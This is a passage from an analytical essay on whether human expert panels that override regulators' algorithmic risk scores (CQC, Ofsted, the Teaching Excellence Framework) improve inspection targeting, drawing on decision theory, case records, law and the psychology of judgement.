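A better model may make fewer easy mistakes, and reviewers may also miss the errors that remain. Language models that check their own work offer a loose analogy. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models corrected 16.7 per cent of its own errors, while the two weaker ones corrected 26.8 and 29.1 per cent. If s similarly falls as e falls, review of a good model will do even worse than the table suggests.

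Reviewers may also pay less attention to a model they trust. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and told them how accurate their AI assistant was. Recruiters whose assistant was right 85 per cent of the time spent less time on each application than those whose assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. They were also less accurate on a scale that took account of their confidence, although the gap was less certain for simple right-or-wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters with no assistant. Inattentive reviewers miss more errors, which lowers s, but they also interfere less, which lowers f. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

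Spotting an error is also easier than correcting it. When experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026), they disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10 per cent of the correct ratings. If they had corrected every error they disagreed with and changed every correct rating they disagreed with, s would be 44 per cent and f would be 10 per cent, and review would reduce the number of errors for any model with an error rate above about 19 per cent. But the experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they seemed to recognise that the AI was wrong.

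The error rate can change once review begins. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied professional tennis, where an algorithm reviews the officials' calls. On balls within 20 mm of the line, officials became more likely to call a ball in by mistake and less likely to call one out by mistake, shifting away from the kind of error that review had overturned. The roles are reversed in regulation, where people review the model, but analysts who know that a panel will check their work might also change how cautiously they set the model's thresholds.

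A regulator therefore has to measure s and f for its own panel and model. The number of overrides is not enough to determine them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two-thirds of the recommendations of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent, depending on which third they reject. Overall accuracy before and after review is not enough either, as Reitich shows with a language model that got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after revising its answers. It may have spoiled eight right answers and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all nine of its errors.

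### When a missed failure costs more than a wasted inspection

Counting errors treats a needless inspection and an undetected failure as equally bad, and few regulators would agree. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let p be the chance that a provider with a low-risk score is in fact poor. Leaving the score alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Raising it to high risk has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Raising it is cheaper if

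p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form of this rule. Acting on the less likely possibility can be right, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a missed failure is five times as bad as a wasted inspection, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or one in six. A panel that raises the risk scores of six providers and finds one of them to be poor has broken even, because the five wasted inspections are together as bad as missing the one failure would have been. Wrong decisions to raise a score can therefore outnumber correct ones by up to five to one before the panel does more harm than good.

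With the same costs, an override in the other direction is much harder to justify. Lowering a high-risk score is worthwhile only if the chance that the provider is poor is below one in six, so at least five out of six such overrides must be correct. The Oxford example is an override of this kind, as are most changes that providers request.

Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines. An inspection takes inspectors' time whether or not the provider is poor, so the cost of a missed failure is the harm an inspection would have prevented, minus the cost of the inspection.

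Regulators rarely state how much worse a missed failure is than a wasted visit, but this can be calculated from the level of risk at which they would inspect. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A regulator could ask its panel members how likely a failure would have to be before they sent in inspectors. A member who answers 10 per cent is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a wasted visit, and one who answers 50 per cent is treating them as equally bad. These two members would override different scores even if they agreed about every fact in the files.

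### When the number of inspections is fixed

The one-in-six rule assumes that the regulator can always pay for another inspection. When Griffiths and colleagues tested Intelligent Monitoring, the CQC had about 1,400 inspectors for 30,261 providers, and the government was reportedly considering large cuts. Under the rule, the CQC would have had to inspect every hospital trust, because even in the low-risk group 81 per cent of trusts were performing poorly.

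If the number of inspections is fixed, each provider that the panel moves up takes the place of another. The cost of an inspection then drops out of the sum, because the regulator carries out the same number either way. What it gains, in failures found, is

chance that the provider moved up is poor − chance that the displaced provider is poor

A provider with a one-in-three chance of being poor is well above the one-in-six threshold, but inspecting it is a mistake if that means a provider with a one-in-two chance goes uninspected.

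Suppose the CQC could have inspected only 50 of the 103 trusts in the study. It would have found 39 poor trusts by following the scores. A panel that swapped ten high-risk trusts for ten low-risk ones at random would, on average, lose 7.8 poor trusts and gain 8.1, a negligible improvement. A perfect panel would swap the 11 sound trusts on the high-risk list for 11 poor ones and find 50 poor trusts. This would still leave 32 of the 82 poor trusts uninspected.

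With a good model, the displaced provider is much more likely to be poor. In the Behavioural Insights Team's model of general practices, the riskiest fifth contained 95 per cent of the inadequate ones, so a practice in that fifth was on average 76 times as likely to be inadequate as one outside it. The displaced practice would presumably be the last in the queue and so less risky than that average, but a panel would still need strong evidence to justify the swap.

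Fixed inspection capacity also reduces the benefit of the Oxford override. If the score is no better than chance and the panel correctly removes Oxford from the list, the inspection goes to a university with only the base-rate chance of failing, about 7 per cent. The panel would need about 14 such corrections to find one more failing university. Mistakenly removing one failing university would cancel the benefit of about 13 correct removals.

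### Broken-leg cases

Some overrides are clearly right. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas in the 1950s, imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. It gives a high probability, but the professor has just broken a leg. In such a broken-leg case, anyone who knows about the injury should override the formula, because the fact is rare, decisive and absent from the data.

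The fact has to be decisive because it must outweigh everything the score already reflects. Suppose a provider has an 80 per cent chance of being poor, or odds of four to one. To bring this down to the one-in-six threshold, or odds of one to five, a new fact must be 20 times as common among sound providers as among poor ones. A fact that is only twice as common among sound providers lowers the chance to 67 per cent, so the inspection should still go ahead. Most of the facts a reviewer learns from a file are probably closer to the second kind.

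A reviewer who adjusts a score for a fact already in the data counts that fact twice. Intelligent Monitoring included whistle-blowers' reports, for example, so a reviewer who raised a hospital's score because of those reports would unintentionally give them extra weight.

Rarity matters because a common fact will appear in many past inspections, which the regulator can use to work out how much weight it deserves without a reviewer's guess. A reviewer who finds a broken leg in every third file is almost certainly treating ordinary facts as decisive.

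Regulators do meet broken-leg cases, in which a reviewer knows a decisive fact that the score misses. A score can be weeks out of date when inspectors arrive, and a care home can lose its manager and most of its nurses in a few days. A reviewer who hears of this should send an inspector, whatever the score. But such facts are rare, so they can improve overall accuracy only a little. If they turn up in two files out of 200, acting on them adds at most one percentage point, and a reviewer who also wrongly overrides three correct scores lowers accuracy overall.

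People may also fail to act firmly enough on a fact of this kind. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues finding that people often blend their own judgement with an algorithm's recommendation. They therefore rely on the algorithm too much when their own knowledge is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. Blending can fail in a broken-leg case because a care home that the reviewer moves only from "low" to "moderate" may still not get a visit.

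### Putting the context into the model

Oxford's individual tuition is a lasting feature, well known in the sector, and other institutions share it, including Cambridge and the conservatoires that teach instruments one to one. It is therefore not a broken-leg case, and the regulator can put it into the model instead of relying on a reviewer to remember it every year.

One way is to record t, the share of a university's teaching that takes place in groups of one or two, and use it to reduce the penalty for low contact hours:

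penalty = weight × shortfall in contact hours × (1 − t)

A university that taught entirely through individual tuition would receive no penalty, while one with equally few hours but no small groups would receive the full penalty. The same rule would apply to Oxford and to a little-known college, so reputation could not affect the result. A university that said it taught in small groups would have to supply a figure. The regulator could also run the new model on old inspections to see whether its predictions improved, which is a much better test than asking whether the Oxford override sounds sensible.

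This also has drawbacks. The regulator would need the figure for every university, and universities would have a reason to describe seminars as tutorials once their scores depended on the figure. With only 13 failed reviews to learn from, an algorithm might also give the new variable a weight that reflects chance. Experts could instead set the weight by hand, as they did for many of the CQC's indicators. The regulator could then test their judgement, which would apply in the same way to every file.

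A better reading of contact hours also would not help much if contact hours, like the indicators Griffiths tested, do little to predict failure. A panel that corrected the Oxford figure would face the same problem, and its members might never find out.

Reviewers can still help find missing variables if they write down the reason for each override. If the same reason keeps coming up, the regulator can collect data on it for every provider and test it in the model.

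## How regulators have arranged expert review, and what their panels changed

Regulators have published a good deal about who reviews their risk scores and what the reviewers look at, but much less about how many scores the reviewers change. Without those counts, nobody can work out how often a real panel corrects errors or makes correct scores wrong. The best figures come from the Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF), a British government scheme that rates universities' teaching gold, silver or bronze. For 2017, outsiders could work out which award the data implied and compare it with the one the panel gave.

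### Ofsted's two stages for schools

Until 2025 Ofsted gave some good schools a full "graded" inspection and others a lighter "ungraded" one. A two-stage risk assessment helped to decide which kind a school would get (Ofsted, 2024). In the first stage, a machine-learning model used a series of decision trees, which repeatedly divide schools into groups according to their data. The model gave each primary and secondary school a score between 0 and 1 for the chance that it would fall below "good" at its next inspection.

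In the second stage, senior inspectors in each region reviewed the results. According to Ofsted's 2023 guidance, they considered any inspections since the last routine one, complaints from parents, statutory warning notices and signs that a school was gaming its figures, such as an exceptionally high number of pupils joining or leaving. They could also consider any other significant concern. This was expert review in the full sense, because the inspectors made the final selection and the score was only one of the things they considered.

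Nearly every item on the inspectors' list was a possible sign of trouble. A warning notice can raise concern about a school with a low risk score, but the absence of one does little to show that a school with a high score is sound. The review was therefore better suited to finding false negatives than false positives. The opposite was true of the Australian process, in which providers explained away their own bad figures. The model's data already included complaints, so inspectors risked counting them twice unless reading a complaint revealed something the model had missed.

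Ofsted did not always let inspectors make the final decision. Under its *Risk assessment methodology* for good and outstanding further education providers, senior inspectors added their regional knowledge, but the data and policy teams made the final selection. For organisations that train new teachers and school leaders, the *Risk assessment methodology* had policy staff review the scores and plan the order of inspections. An "expert" reviewer could therefore be an official with no direct knowledge of the providers.

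Ofsted has since withdrawn the guidance for schools because it was out of date. The Key's *Need-to-know*, a briefing for school governors, reported that the inspection arrangements introduced in November 2025 ended ungraded inspections. The choice that the model helped to make therefore no longer exists. Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2025) says that Ofsted will inspect each school about once every four years, within a legal limit of five school years, and sooner if it has concerns.

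For inspections from September 2026, Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* sets out which schools will get their first full inspection sooner, about two and a half years after their latest report. They include schools that inspectors judged to require improvement, and good or outstanding schools where an ungraded visit raised doubts about the grade. Schools with the weakest results go into a separate monitoring programme. The timing depends mainly on what inspectors found last time, and a headteacher can work it out from a table. Ofsted's account of inspection timing mentions neither a risk score nor a review by senior inspectors. Ofsted may still use a model to order schools within the four-year period, but its published rule is closer to HEFCE's old rule for universities than to machine learning with expert review.

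### Teacher training without the desk-based review

Ofsted kept risk assessment for teacher-training providers but removed the expert stage. Under its *Risk assessment methodology* (2020) for these providers, staff first gave each one a risk score based on how its inspection grades had changed. They considered this score alongside the time since the last inspection and any known concerns, and gave priority to new providers. Senior inspectors then carried out a "more in-depth desk-based review" of complaints, survey inspection results and any other significant concerns.

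On 5 November 2025, Ofsted announced that it had "streamlined" the process by removing this review, and gave no other reason. Inspections restarted in January 2026 on a four-year cycle, and Ofsted told providers in *Initial teacher education inspections* (2026) that risk assessment would determine their timing. Risk assessment also determines timing under the arrangements from September 2026. Ofsted adds in *Inspection information for initial teacher education (ITE)* that some providers may have more than one inspection in a cycle because of risk assessment.

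Two reasonable inferences support the change. The first stage already covered known concerns, so the reviewers may have been reading much of the same information again. Ofsted also intends to inspect every provider within four years, so a wrong score delays an inspection rather than preventing it. The obvious way to justify the change would have been to compare the order of inspections before and after the senior inspectors' review, but Ofsted gave no such comparison when it announced the decision. The comparison would have shown whether the review changed the order often enough to be worth senior inspectors' time. If it did, Ofsted would still have needed to know whether the changes led inspectors to poor providers sooner.

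### The CQC's risk categories

The Care Quality Commission has kept human review, but inspection teams do it instead of a panel. It described its current system in March 2026 in *Risk Categorisation*, one of the records that British public bodies publish about the algorithms they use. Each month the system puts services into one of three categories (medium, high or very high), producing about 46,000 scores.

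The CQC has risk models for adult social care, general practice, independent healthcare, and urgent and emergency care. The models use information such as whistle-blowers' reports, safeguarding alerts, feedback from patients and whether a service has a registered manager. The CQC then uses a set of rules to combine the model's score with the service's last inspection rating. Where it has no model, it uses only the rules.

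| Category | A service is in this category if |
|---|---|
| Very high | its model score is very high; or its rating is "inadequate"; or its rating is "requires improvement" and more than five years old; or it has been registered for at least two years without a rating |
| High | its model score is high; or it has no model score and has either a "requires improvement" rating between one and five years old or a "good" or "outstanding" rating more than six years old; or its previous rating was "insufficient evidence to rate" |
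| Medium | its model score is medium or low; or it has no model score and a more recent rating than those above |

The rules give considerable weight to how long ago inspectors last visited. A general practice rated "requires improvement" six years ago goes into the top category even if its model score is now low. The rules also treat the absence of a model as a reason for caution. A service rated "good" eight years ago is high risk if the CQC has no model for it, but medium risk if a model gives it a reassuring score. This difference makes sense only if the model is good enough to stand in for a recent inspection.

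Inspectors see the category on the service's page, along with the main data behind it, and use it to decide which services to assess first. The CQC says that "local insight and information can override the score, if required", but it does not report how often inspectors override a score, in which direction, for what reasons or with what results. It also does not explain whether they have to record an override. Its staff check the scores each month before inspectors see them, to confirm that the rules have worked properly rather than to judge particular services.

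The CQC tests the categories against inspection results but gives no figures. This test also has the selective labels problem if inspectors follow the categories. The CQC tracks how many people view the scores, and the only risk it lists is that inspectors will not use them when deciding about inspections, which it addresses with guidance and regular meetings with inspectors. Inspectors who ignored the CQC's earlier hospital scores would have lost very little. Whether ignoring the new categories matters depends on how accurate they are, so accuracy figures would be more useful to inspectors than further demonstrations of the dashboard.

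The CQC is also developing a machine-learning model to prioritise inspections of care homes. The Behavioural Insights Team had little success with care homes in 2017, so it will be worth comparing how well the new model predicts the results of later inspections with and without inspectors' changes to its scores.

### The Teaching Excellence Framework in 2017

The TEF is the closest case to the panel that Griffiths criticised. It had a fixed rule for turning data into a recommendation, and a panel of experts could depart from it. The TEF rewarded good teaching rather than choosing universities for inspection, but an error still mattered to a university's reputation.

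The data consisted of core metrics on student satisfaction, drop-out rates and graduates' employment. Assessors compared each figure with a benchmark, the result to be expected from a university with similar students and subjects. If the figure was significantly better than the benchmark, the university received a positive flag, and if it was significantly worse, a negative one. Kernohan, in *TEF results*, an article for Wonkhe, sets out how the flags led to a starting award, which the government called the "initial hypothesis":

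- Gold for three or more positive flags and no negative ones
- Bronze for two or more negative flags, however many positive ones there were
- Silver for everybody else

A university with four positive flags and two negative ones therefore started at Bronze, below a university with no flags at all.

Next, assessors looked at the same metrics for separate groups of students and at the university's size, location and intake. They then read its provider submission, a document of up to 15 pages in which the university made its own case. Under the guidance, the more clear-cut the flags were, the less likely the submission should be to change the award. Assessors worked alone and then in groups, with one student for every two academics, and the panel made the final decisions.

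Kernohan found that the panel had changed the starting award of 36 universities and alternative providers. It raised 33 and lowered three. Of those it raised, 17 went from Bronze to Silver, 15 from Silver to Gold, and one, the Royal Veterinary College, from Bronze to Gold. According to the Department for Education's *Teaching Excellence and Student Outcomes Framework* (2017), a review of the year's lessons, 140 institutions of these types received one of the three awards. The panel therefore overrode the rule in about a quarter of cases. (Kernohan also gives a total of 64 changes among all 295 participants, including further education colleges. That figure is doubtful, because exactly 64 participants had provisional awards, which involved no starting award to change.)

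The panels overrode the metrics often, even though the metrics were supposed to carry the most weight. Gillard (2017), a mathematician at Cardiff University, studied providers close to the borderline and also concluded that the submissions would have had a significant effect on the awards.

The panel raised 11 awards for every one it lowered. This may be partly because the starting rule was harsh on universities with mixed results, which left the panel many Bronze awards to reconsider. But the extra evidence was also one-sided, as it was in Australia, because the universities wrote it themselves. Assessors told the Department for Education that they had checked the claims in the submissions against the data. This guards against universities exaggerating their successes, but does little to reveal failures they leave out.

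Location and reputation may also have influenced the panel. Twelve of the 33 institutions that moved up were in London, where Kernohan thought the panel had given some leeway for poor student satisfaction scores. Eight belonged to the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities. Times Higher Education's *TEF 2017* asked why the panel had raised some large institutions and not others. The upgrades could mean that the panel correctly allowed for the difficulties of teaching in London, or that it was too kind to famous institutions.

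### Whether the panel's changes were right

The Department for Education concluded that the process had been fair and the findings robust. Much of its evidence came from a survey of the participating universities and from focus groups in which assessors and panel members overwhelmingly approved of the process they had just carried out. Their approval is useful to know about, but it doesn't show that their judgements were correct.

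The department also ran a statistical check, published separately as *Teaching Excellence and Student Outcomes Framework* (2017). Its analysts looked for links between the final awards of 231 providers and their region, type and mix of students. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found no statistically significant difference between providers in London and the South East and those in other regions, or between types of provider. This is some evidence against a large regional bias, although with so few providers the test could easily have missed a modest one. The test also used the final awards, which reflected both the metrics and the panel's changes. It would not have detected a panel that moved the wrong universities up if the mistakes were spread evenly across regions and other groups.

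The panel's handling of data on part-time students is more worrying. Its members knew that the metrics worked badly for universities with many of them, and believed that they had "managed to work robustly around this". Yet none of the 15 providers with more than 60 per cent part-time students won Gold, whereas about four would have at the overall rate. The panel may have corrected too little for the flaw. Perhaps none of the 15 deserved Gold, but the department took the problem seriously enough to change the procedure.

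Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the 36 changes were right. This would have been difficult because the TEF had no later inspection to check them against. Researchers could have run a partial test by taking universities with the same flags in 2017 and comparing the metrics of those the panel raised with those it did not over the next few years. If the panel had spotted real quality that the first metrics missed, the universities it raised should have done better later. The test would still have favoured changes that later metrics supported, and it could not have detected good teaching that the metrics never pick up.

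Universities could appeal, but they challenged very few of the panel's decisions. The Office for Students' *Previous TEF ratings* lists 18 appeals from 2017, after which the University of East Anglia moved from Silver to Gold.

### What changed after 2017

The government kept the panel but adjusted the rule applied before its review. It halved the weight of the student survey. It also told assessors to treat a very high or very low figure as a flag even if it was close to the benchmark, because a university with 96 per cent satisfaction has little room to beat its benchmark by two points. For a university with large numbers of both full-time and part-time students, assessors had to work out two starting awards and combine them. Changes like these made the formula account for recurring reasons to override it.

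The government also considered having a computer produce the starting award. This would have saved some work, since the flag rule was purely mechanical, but the assessors opposed it because they felt that working through the figures by hand helped them begin forming a judgement. That may be true, but doing so also makes the panel's judgement less independent of the metrics, because assessors reach a provisional award before they open the submission.

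Thirteen universities that entered again in 2018 improved on their 2017 result. Liverpool and Southampton rose from Bronze to Silver, and Durham and York from Silver to Gold. Times Higher Education's *TEF 2018* asked whether their teaching had improved or the method had become more lenient. A year is a short time to transform a university's teaching, so the new method is at least a plausible explanation. If that explanation is right, some of the 2017 awards were too low by the government's revised standard, and the panel had not raised them.

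Shirley Pearce, a former vice-chancellor, then reviewed the scheme. In *Independent Review of the Teaching Excellence and Student Outcomes Framework (TEF)*, she credited the panels and their leaders with much of the scheme's success, but identified problems to fix before it could be widely respected. She wanted universities to receive separate ratings for different aspects of their work as well as an overall one.

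The Office for Students, which had taken over the TEF, ran the revised exercise in 2023 with 228 providers. *Celebrating excellence in higher education with TEF 2023*, by Chris Husbands, who chaired the panel, contrasts this exercise with the first TEF, which gave a single rating. The 2023 panel rated students' experience and outcomes separately before reaching an overall rating, and it could withhold an award by deciding that a provider "requires improvement". Students could send in their own submission, so the panel no longer heard only the university's explanation of the figures. Wonkhe's *TEF results 2023* reported that 53 results were still pending when the first were published, because providers could challenge them.

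The revised TEF also dropped the starting award. The metrics could supply no more than half of the evidence of excellence, and the panel weighed all the evidence together. This gave the panel more freedom and removed the awkward rule that put a university with four good results and two bad ones in the bottom category. But outsiders can no longer repeat Kernohan's count, which was the simplest way to check how the panel used its freedom, because the data no longer produce a recommendation to compare with the panel's decision.

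### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A regulator might want human review even if it did not improve accuracy, partly because of public law. English courts do not allow a public body to "fetter its discretion", which means applying a rule so rigidly that it refuses to consider whether a case is an exception. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a public body may adopt a precise policy, even one that amounts to a rule, as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

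A regulator that chose where to send inspectors by score alone and refused to consider anything else could be open to challenge on this ground. But the principle requires much less than a panel that reconsiders every score. A regulator could follow its model in ordinary cases and allow an exception when a provider or inspector brought it important new information. This would cover broken-leg cases while giving reviewers few chances to change correct scores. Griffiths's objection to routine overriding is therefore compatible with the law on discretion.

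Another reason for expert review is accountability. When a regulator misses a dangerous care home, Parliament and the public want a named person to explain what happened, and pointing to the model's low score explains little. Review makes someone responsible for answering, but that person can be wrongly blamed if they had 200 files to read that day and no realistic chance of finding the error.

People also expect a reviewer to be able to explain a decision. With Griffiths's university model, it would have been hard to tell a vice-chancellor why a change in the share of mature students justified a visit. A reviewer can give reasons in ordinary language, but these explain the reviewer's decision, not the score, and they may lack detail. In 2017 the TEF panel published a statement of findings for each award, with only positive comments. Some people wanted the statements to include weaknesses.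 Others feared this would harm universities' reputations, and argued that a university could tell where it had done badly from what its statement left out.

Finally, the people being regulated may accept a decision more readily if a human has made it. When news of Ofsted's machine-learning model alarmed schools, Sean Harford, then its national director for education, replied that he could see why the words had given people "a bit of a fright". Tes reported his assurance that senior inspectors would "thoroughly review the selection of schools for inspection". Reassurance is a good reason to have a review, but it also gives regulators an incentive to keep an ineffective one, because a review can reassure schools even if inspectors never change a selection.

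### Data protection law and the EU AI Act

Laws on automated decisions mostly protect people rather than organisations, so they have limited effect on regulators' risk scores. UK data protection law covers information about identifiable living individuals. It normally doesn't cover a score for a hospital trust or a university, but it does cover any patients' or employees' details in the records used to produce the score.

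The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on decisions made about people without "meaningful human involvement". It lets organisations make more of these decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive information such as health records. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, that person must be able to find out about it, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Approving every score without looking at it would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

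Some childminders and doctors work alone, so a score for their service may also be personal data about them. The CQC states that it uses no personal data in its categories and did not need a data protection impact assessment. That position is harder to apply to a provider who is one named person than to a company that owns 50 care homes. Even for a sole provider, a decision to inspect sooner may not affect them significantly enough to trigger the rules on automated decisions.

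The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. In education and public services, the Act's list covers systems that make or inform decisions about individuals, such as who gets a university place, how well a student has done or who qualifies for benefits. A system that ranks schools or hospitals for inspection is not on the list. A school inspectorate in an EU country could therefore use a model like Ofsted's without the Act requiring a panel, though national law might require some form of review. The Act also excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people, which probably describes the CQC's rules for combining scores and ratings. It does not govern an English regulator that uses its scores only in England.

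### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep the power to override the algorithm, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the policies relied on people to catch an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggested that people were bad at this. He concluded that oversight gave a false sense of security, and that governments could use it to justify adopting flawed tools and then blame the overseers when something went wrong.

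The argument fits the QAA's proposal, as Griffiths reported it, uncomfortably well, because adding a panel would have let the QAA keep a risk-based system whose scores had failed their test. Ofsted also cited the senior inspectors to worried schools as a reason for trust, although its model may have been fairly good, judging by tests of similar models.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the tool suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to have a say on the evidence. He does not recommend leaving the algorithm to run by itself. To meet his standard, the CQC would need to show that inspectors' overrides improve the choice of whom to visit, not just that overrides are possible.

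Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that unreliable reviewers are a reason to organise review better. He accepts that individual overseers will make mistakes and proposes the safeguards that democracies use for other people with power, such as collective decisions, limited terms, a duty to give reasons and scrutiny of the overseers. The TEF panel had several such safeguards, including group decisions, rules on conflicts of interest and appeals. These made it harder for one careless or biased assessor to decide an award, but the panel still had no way to learn which of its 36 changes were mistakes.

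Another reply is that Green's standard is demanding. An agency cannot measure how well its reviewers perform until they have reviewed some scores, and a ban on untested oversight could leave it with its old, informal way of choosing whom to inspect, which is also untested. A trial would avoid most of this difficulty. Senior inspectors could review the scores for a year and record their overrides, while Ofsted or the CQC inspected a random sample of the providers on which the reviewers and the model disagreed. Sampling at random would avoid the problem of selective labels.

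## What the psychology of judgement predicts about reviewers

Regulators have published too little to show how many of their reviewers' overrides do harm. Psychologists' experiments on human judgement give reasons to expect particular mistakes. But most of the participants were students judging strangers or answering general knowledge questions, and none was reviewing a regulator's risk scores, so applying the results to someone reading a provider's file is an inference.

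### Resemblance and base rates

People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical example, a shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested this with a character sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., who was clever but uncreative, liked tidy systems and had little feeling for other people. They asked 114 psychology postgraduates to rank nine fields of study by how likely Tom was to be in each. Another 69 people ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each, and a third group of 65 estimated the share of students in each field.

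The rankings by likelihood and by resemblance were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. The number of students in each field should have strongly affected the likelihood ranking, but it seems to have had no effect. More than 95 per cent of the postgraduates thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the estimated share of students was 7 per cent for computer science and 20 per cent for humanities and education. They also had little faith in the kind of personality test on which the sketch was supposedly based.

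In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate. They told 85 people that some sketches had been drawn at random from a set describing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that the set described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When asked about a man with no sketch, both groups correctly used the base rate, putting the chance that he was an engineer at 30 and 70 per cent. When they had a sketch to read, their average answers were 50 and 55 per cent. If 50 per cent was right for the first group, the second group should have said about 84 per cent. Both groups answered 50 per cent even for a sketch written to reveal nothing about the man's job.

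A reviewer could make the same mistake with a university's file. Suppose the file shows a pattern five times as common among failing universities as among sound ones. At the base rate of about 7 per cent in Griffiths's data, a university with that pattern still has only about a 27 per cent chance of failing. A reviewer who thinks the file looks just like a failing university's may put the chance far higher and order a needless inspection. The same habit could lead a reviewer to overlook a poor university that looks like a good one.

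Warning reviewers that their evidence is weak may not help much. Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that people like them made correct predictions from personality sketches 55 per cent of the time, and told others the figure was 27 per cent. The second group was less confident, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates.

People also tend to expect small samples to be as reliable as large ones. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. They asked 95 undergraduates which would have more days when over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Only 21 chose the smaller hospital, which is the right answer because percentages vary more when the numbers are small, while 53 thought the hospitals would be about the same. A care home with 15 residents can have an alarming rate of falls in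 one month through bad luck, and a reviewer who forgets how small the home is will read too much into the figure.

### Availability

Another shortcut, the availability heuristic, is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1973 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names. Each recording had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down the names, remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest.

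*Human vs Machine*, Thea Snow's article for Nesta about public employees who use algorithms, illustrates how a recently heard story might lead someone to override a risk score. An invented social worker, Molly, takes a call about a family in which the parents shout and the children cry. Her risk tool rates the child as low risk, but she sends the case on for assessment because a colleague told her that morning about a child who died after reports of shouting parents were not taken further.

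A hospital inspector who has just read about a scandal might raise the risk score of every trust that resembles the one in the news. If the resemblance is superficial, the new scores will be less accurate. Some of these overrides could still be worth making if a missed failure is much worse than a wasted inspection, but what an inspector happens to remember is a poor basis for deciding how cautious to be. The inspector would probably pay too little attention to less dramatic problems, such as months of bad record-keeping.

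### Anchoring

When people start from a number and adjust it, they usually adjust too little. This is called anchoring, and it happens even when the number is plainly irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel land on 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it land on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

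If the model works, a risk score is a much more sensible starting point than a number from a wheel of fortune. Anchoring would then help by keeping reviewers close to a score that is usually right. But reviewers would also find a useless score hard to ignore, and some of its errors would carry over into their own judgement.

Anchoring doesn't fit Griffiths's objection very well, because he worries that reviewers will change too many scores, whereas anchored reviewers change too few. They would correct fewer errors but also spoil fewer correct scores.

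### First impressions and confidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to interpret new evidence to fit. Kahneman and Tversky saw something like it when they told the 114 postgraduates that Tom W. was in fact training to teach disabled children, and asked for a theory that would explain his choice. Only 24 per cent mentioned the obvious explanation, that the sketch was wrong. Most of the others searched the sketch for a detail that would fit, such as Tom's "deep moral sense".

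Kahneman described a similar habit to the writer Annie Duke in the interview *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. He said that people who conduct unstructured interviews form an impression quickly and spend the rest of the time justifying it. A reviewer might likewise decide on the first page that a university has few contact hours because it teaches in small groups, then treat the students' complaints on the tenth page as isolated cases.

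People can also feel sure of a prediction for bad reasons. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants written accounts of several student teachers, each giving one practice lesson. Some participants rated the lessons, while others predicted how good the teachers would be five years later. The two sets of judgements were identical, although a good lesson is only weak evidence of a good career. People feel unjustified confidence when the evidence seems to match the outcome they predict, which Tversky and Kahneman called the "illusion of validity".

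As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman watched groups of soldiers try to solve a problem and was sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, he recalled in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011). Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), reported that results from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless. Even after learning this, they wrote, he still felt that he understood each candidate.

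Confidence also rises when several pieces of evidence agree, even if they agree only because they measure the same thing. A college's file might show falling applications, income and staff numbers. A reviewer could count these as three separate warnings, even though they all reflect a shortage of students.

### Bias and noise

All these mistakes are biases, but reviewers' judgements also contain noise. Even a single reviewer may judge the same file differently on Monday and Friday. Kahneman and Klein regard such inconsistency as a major weakness of informal judgement.

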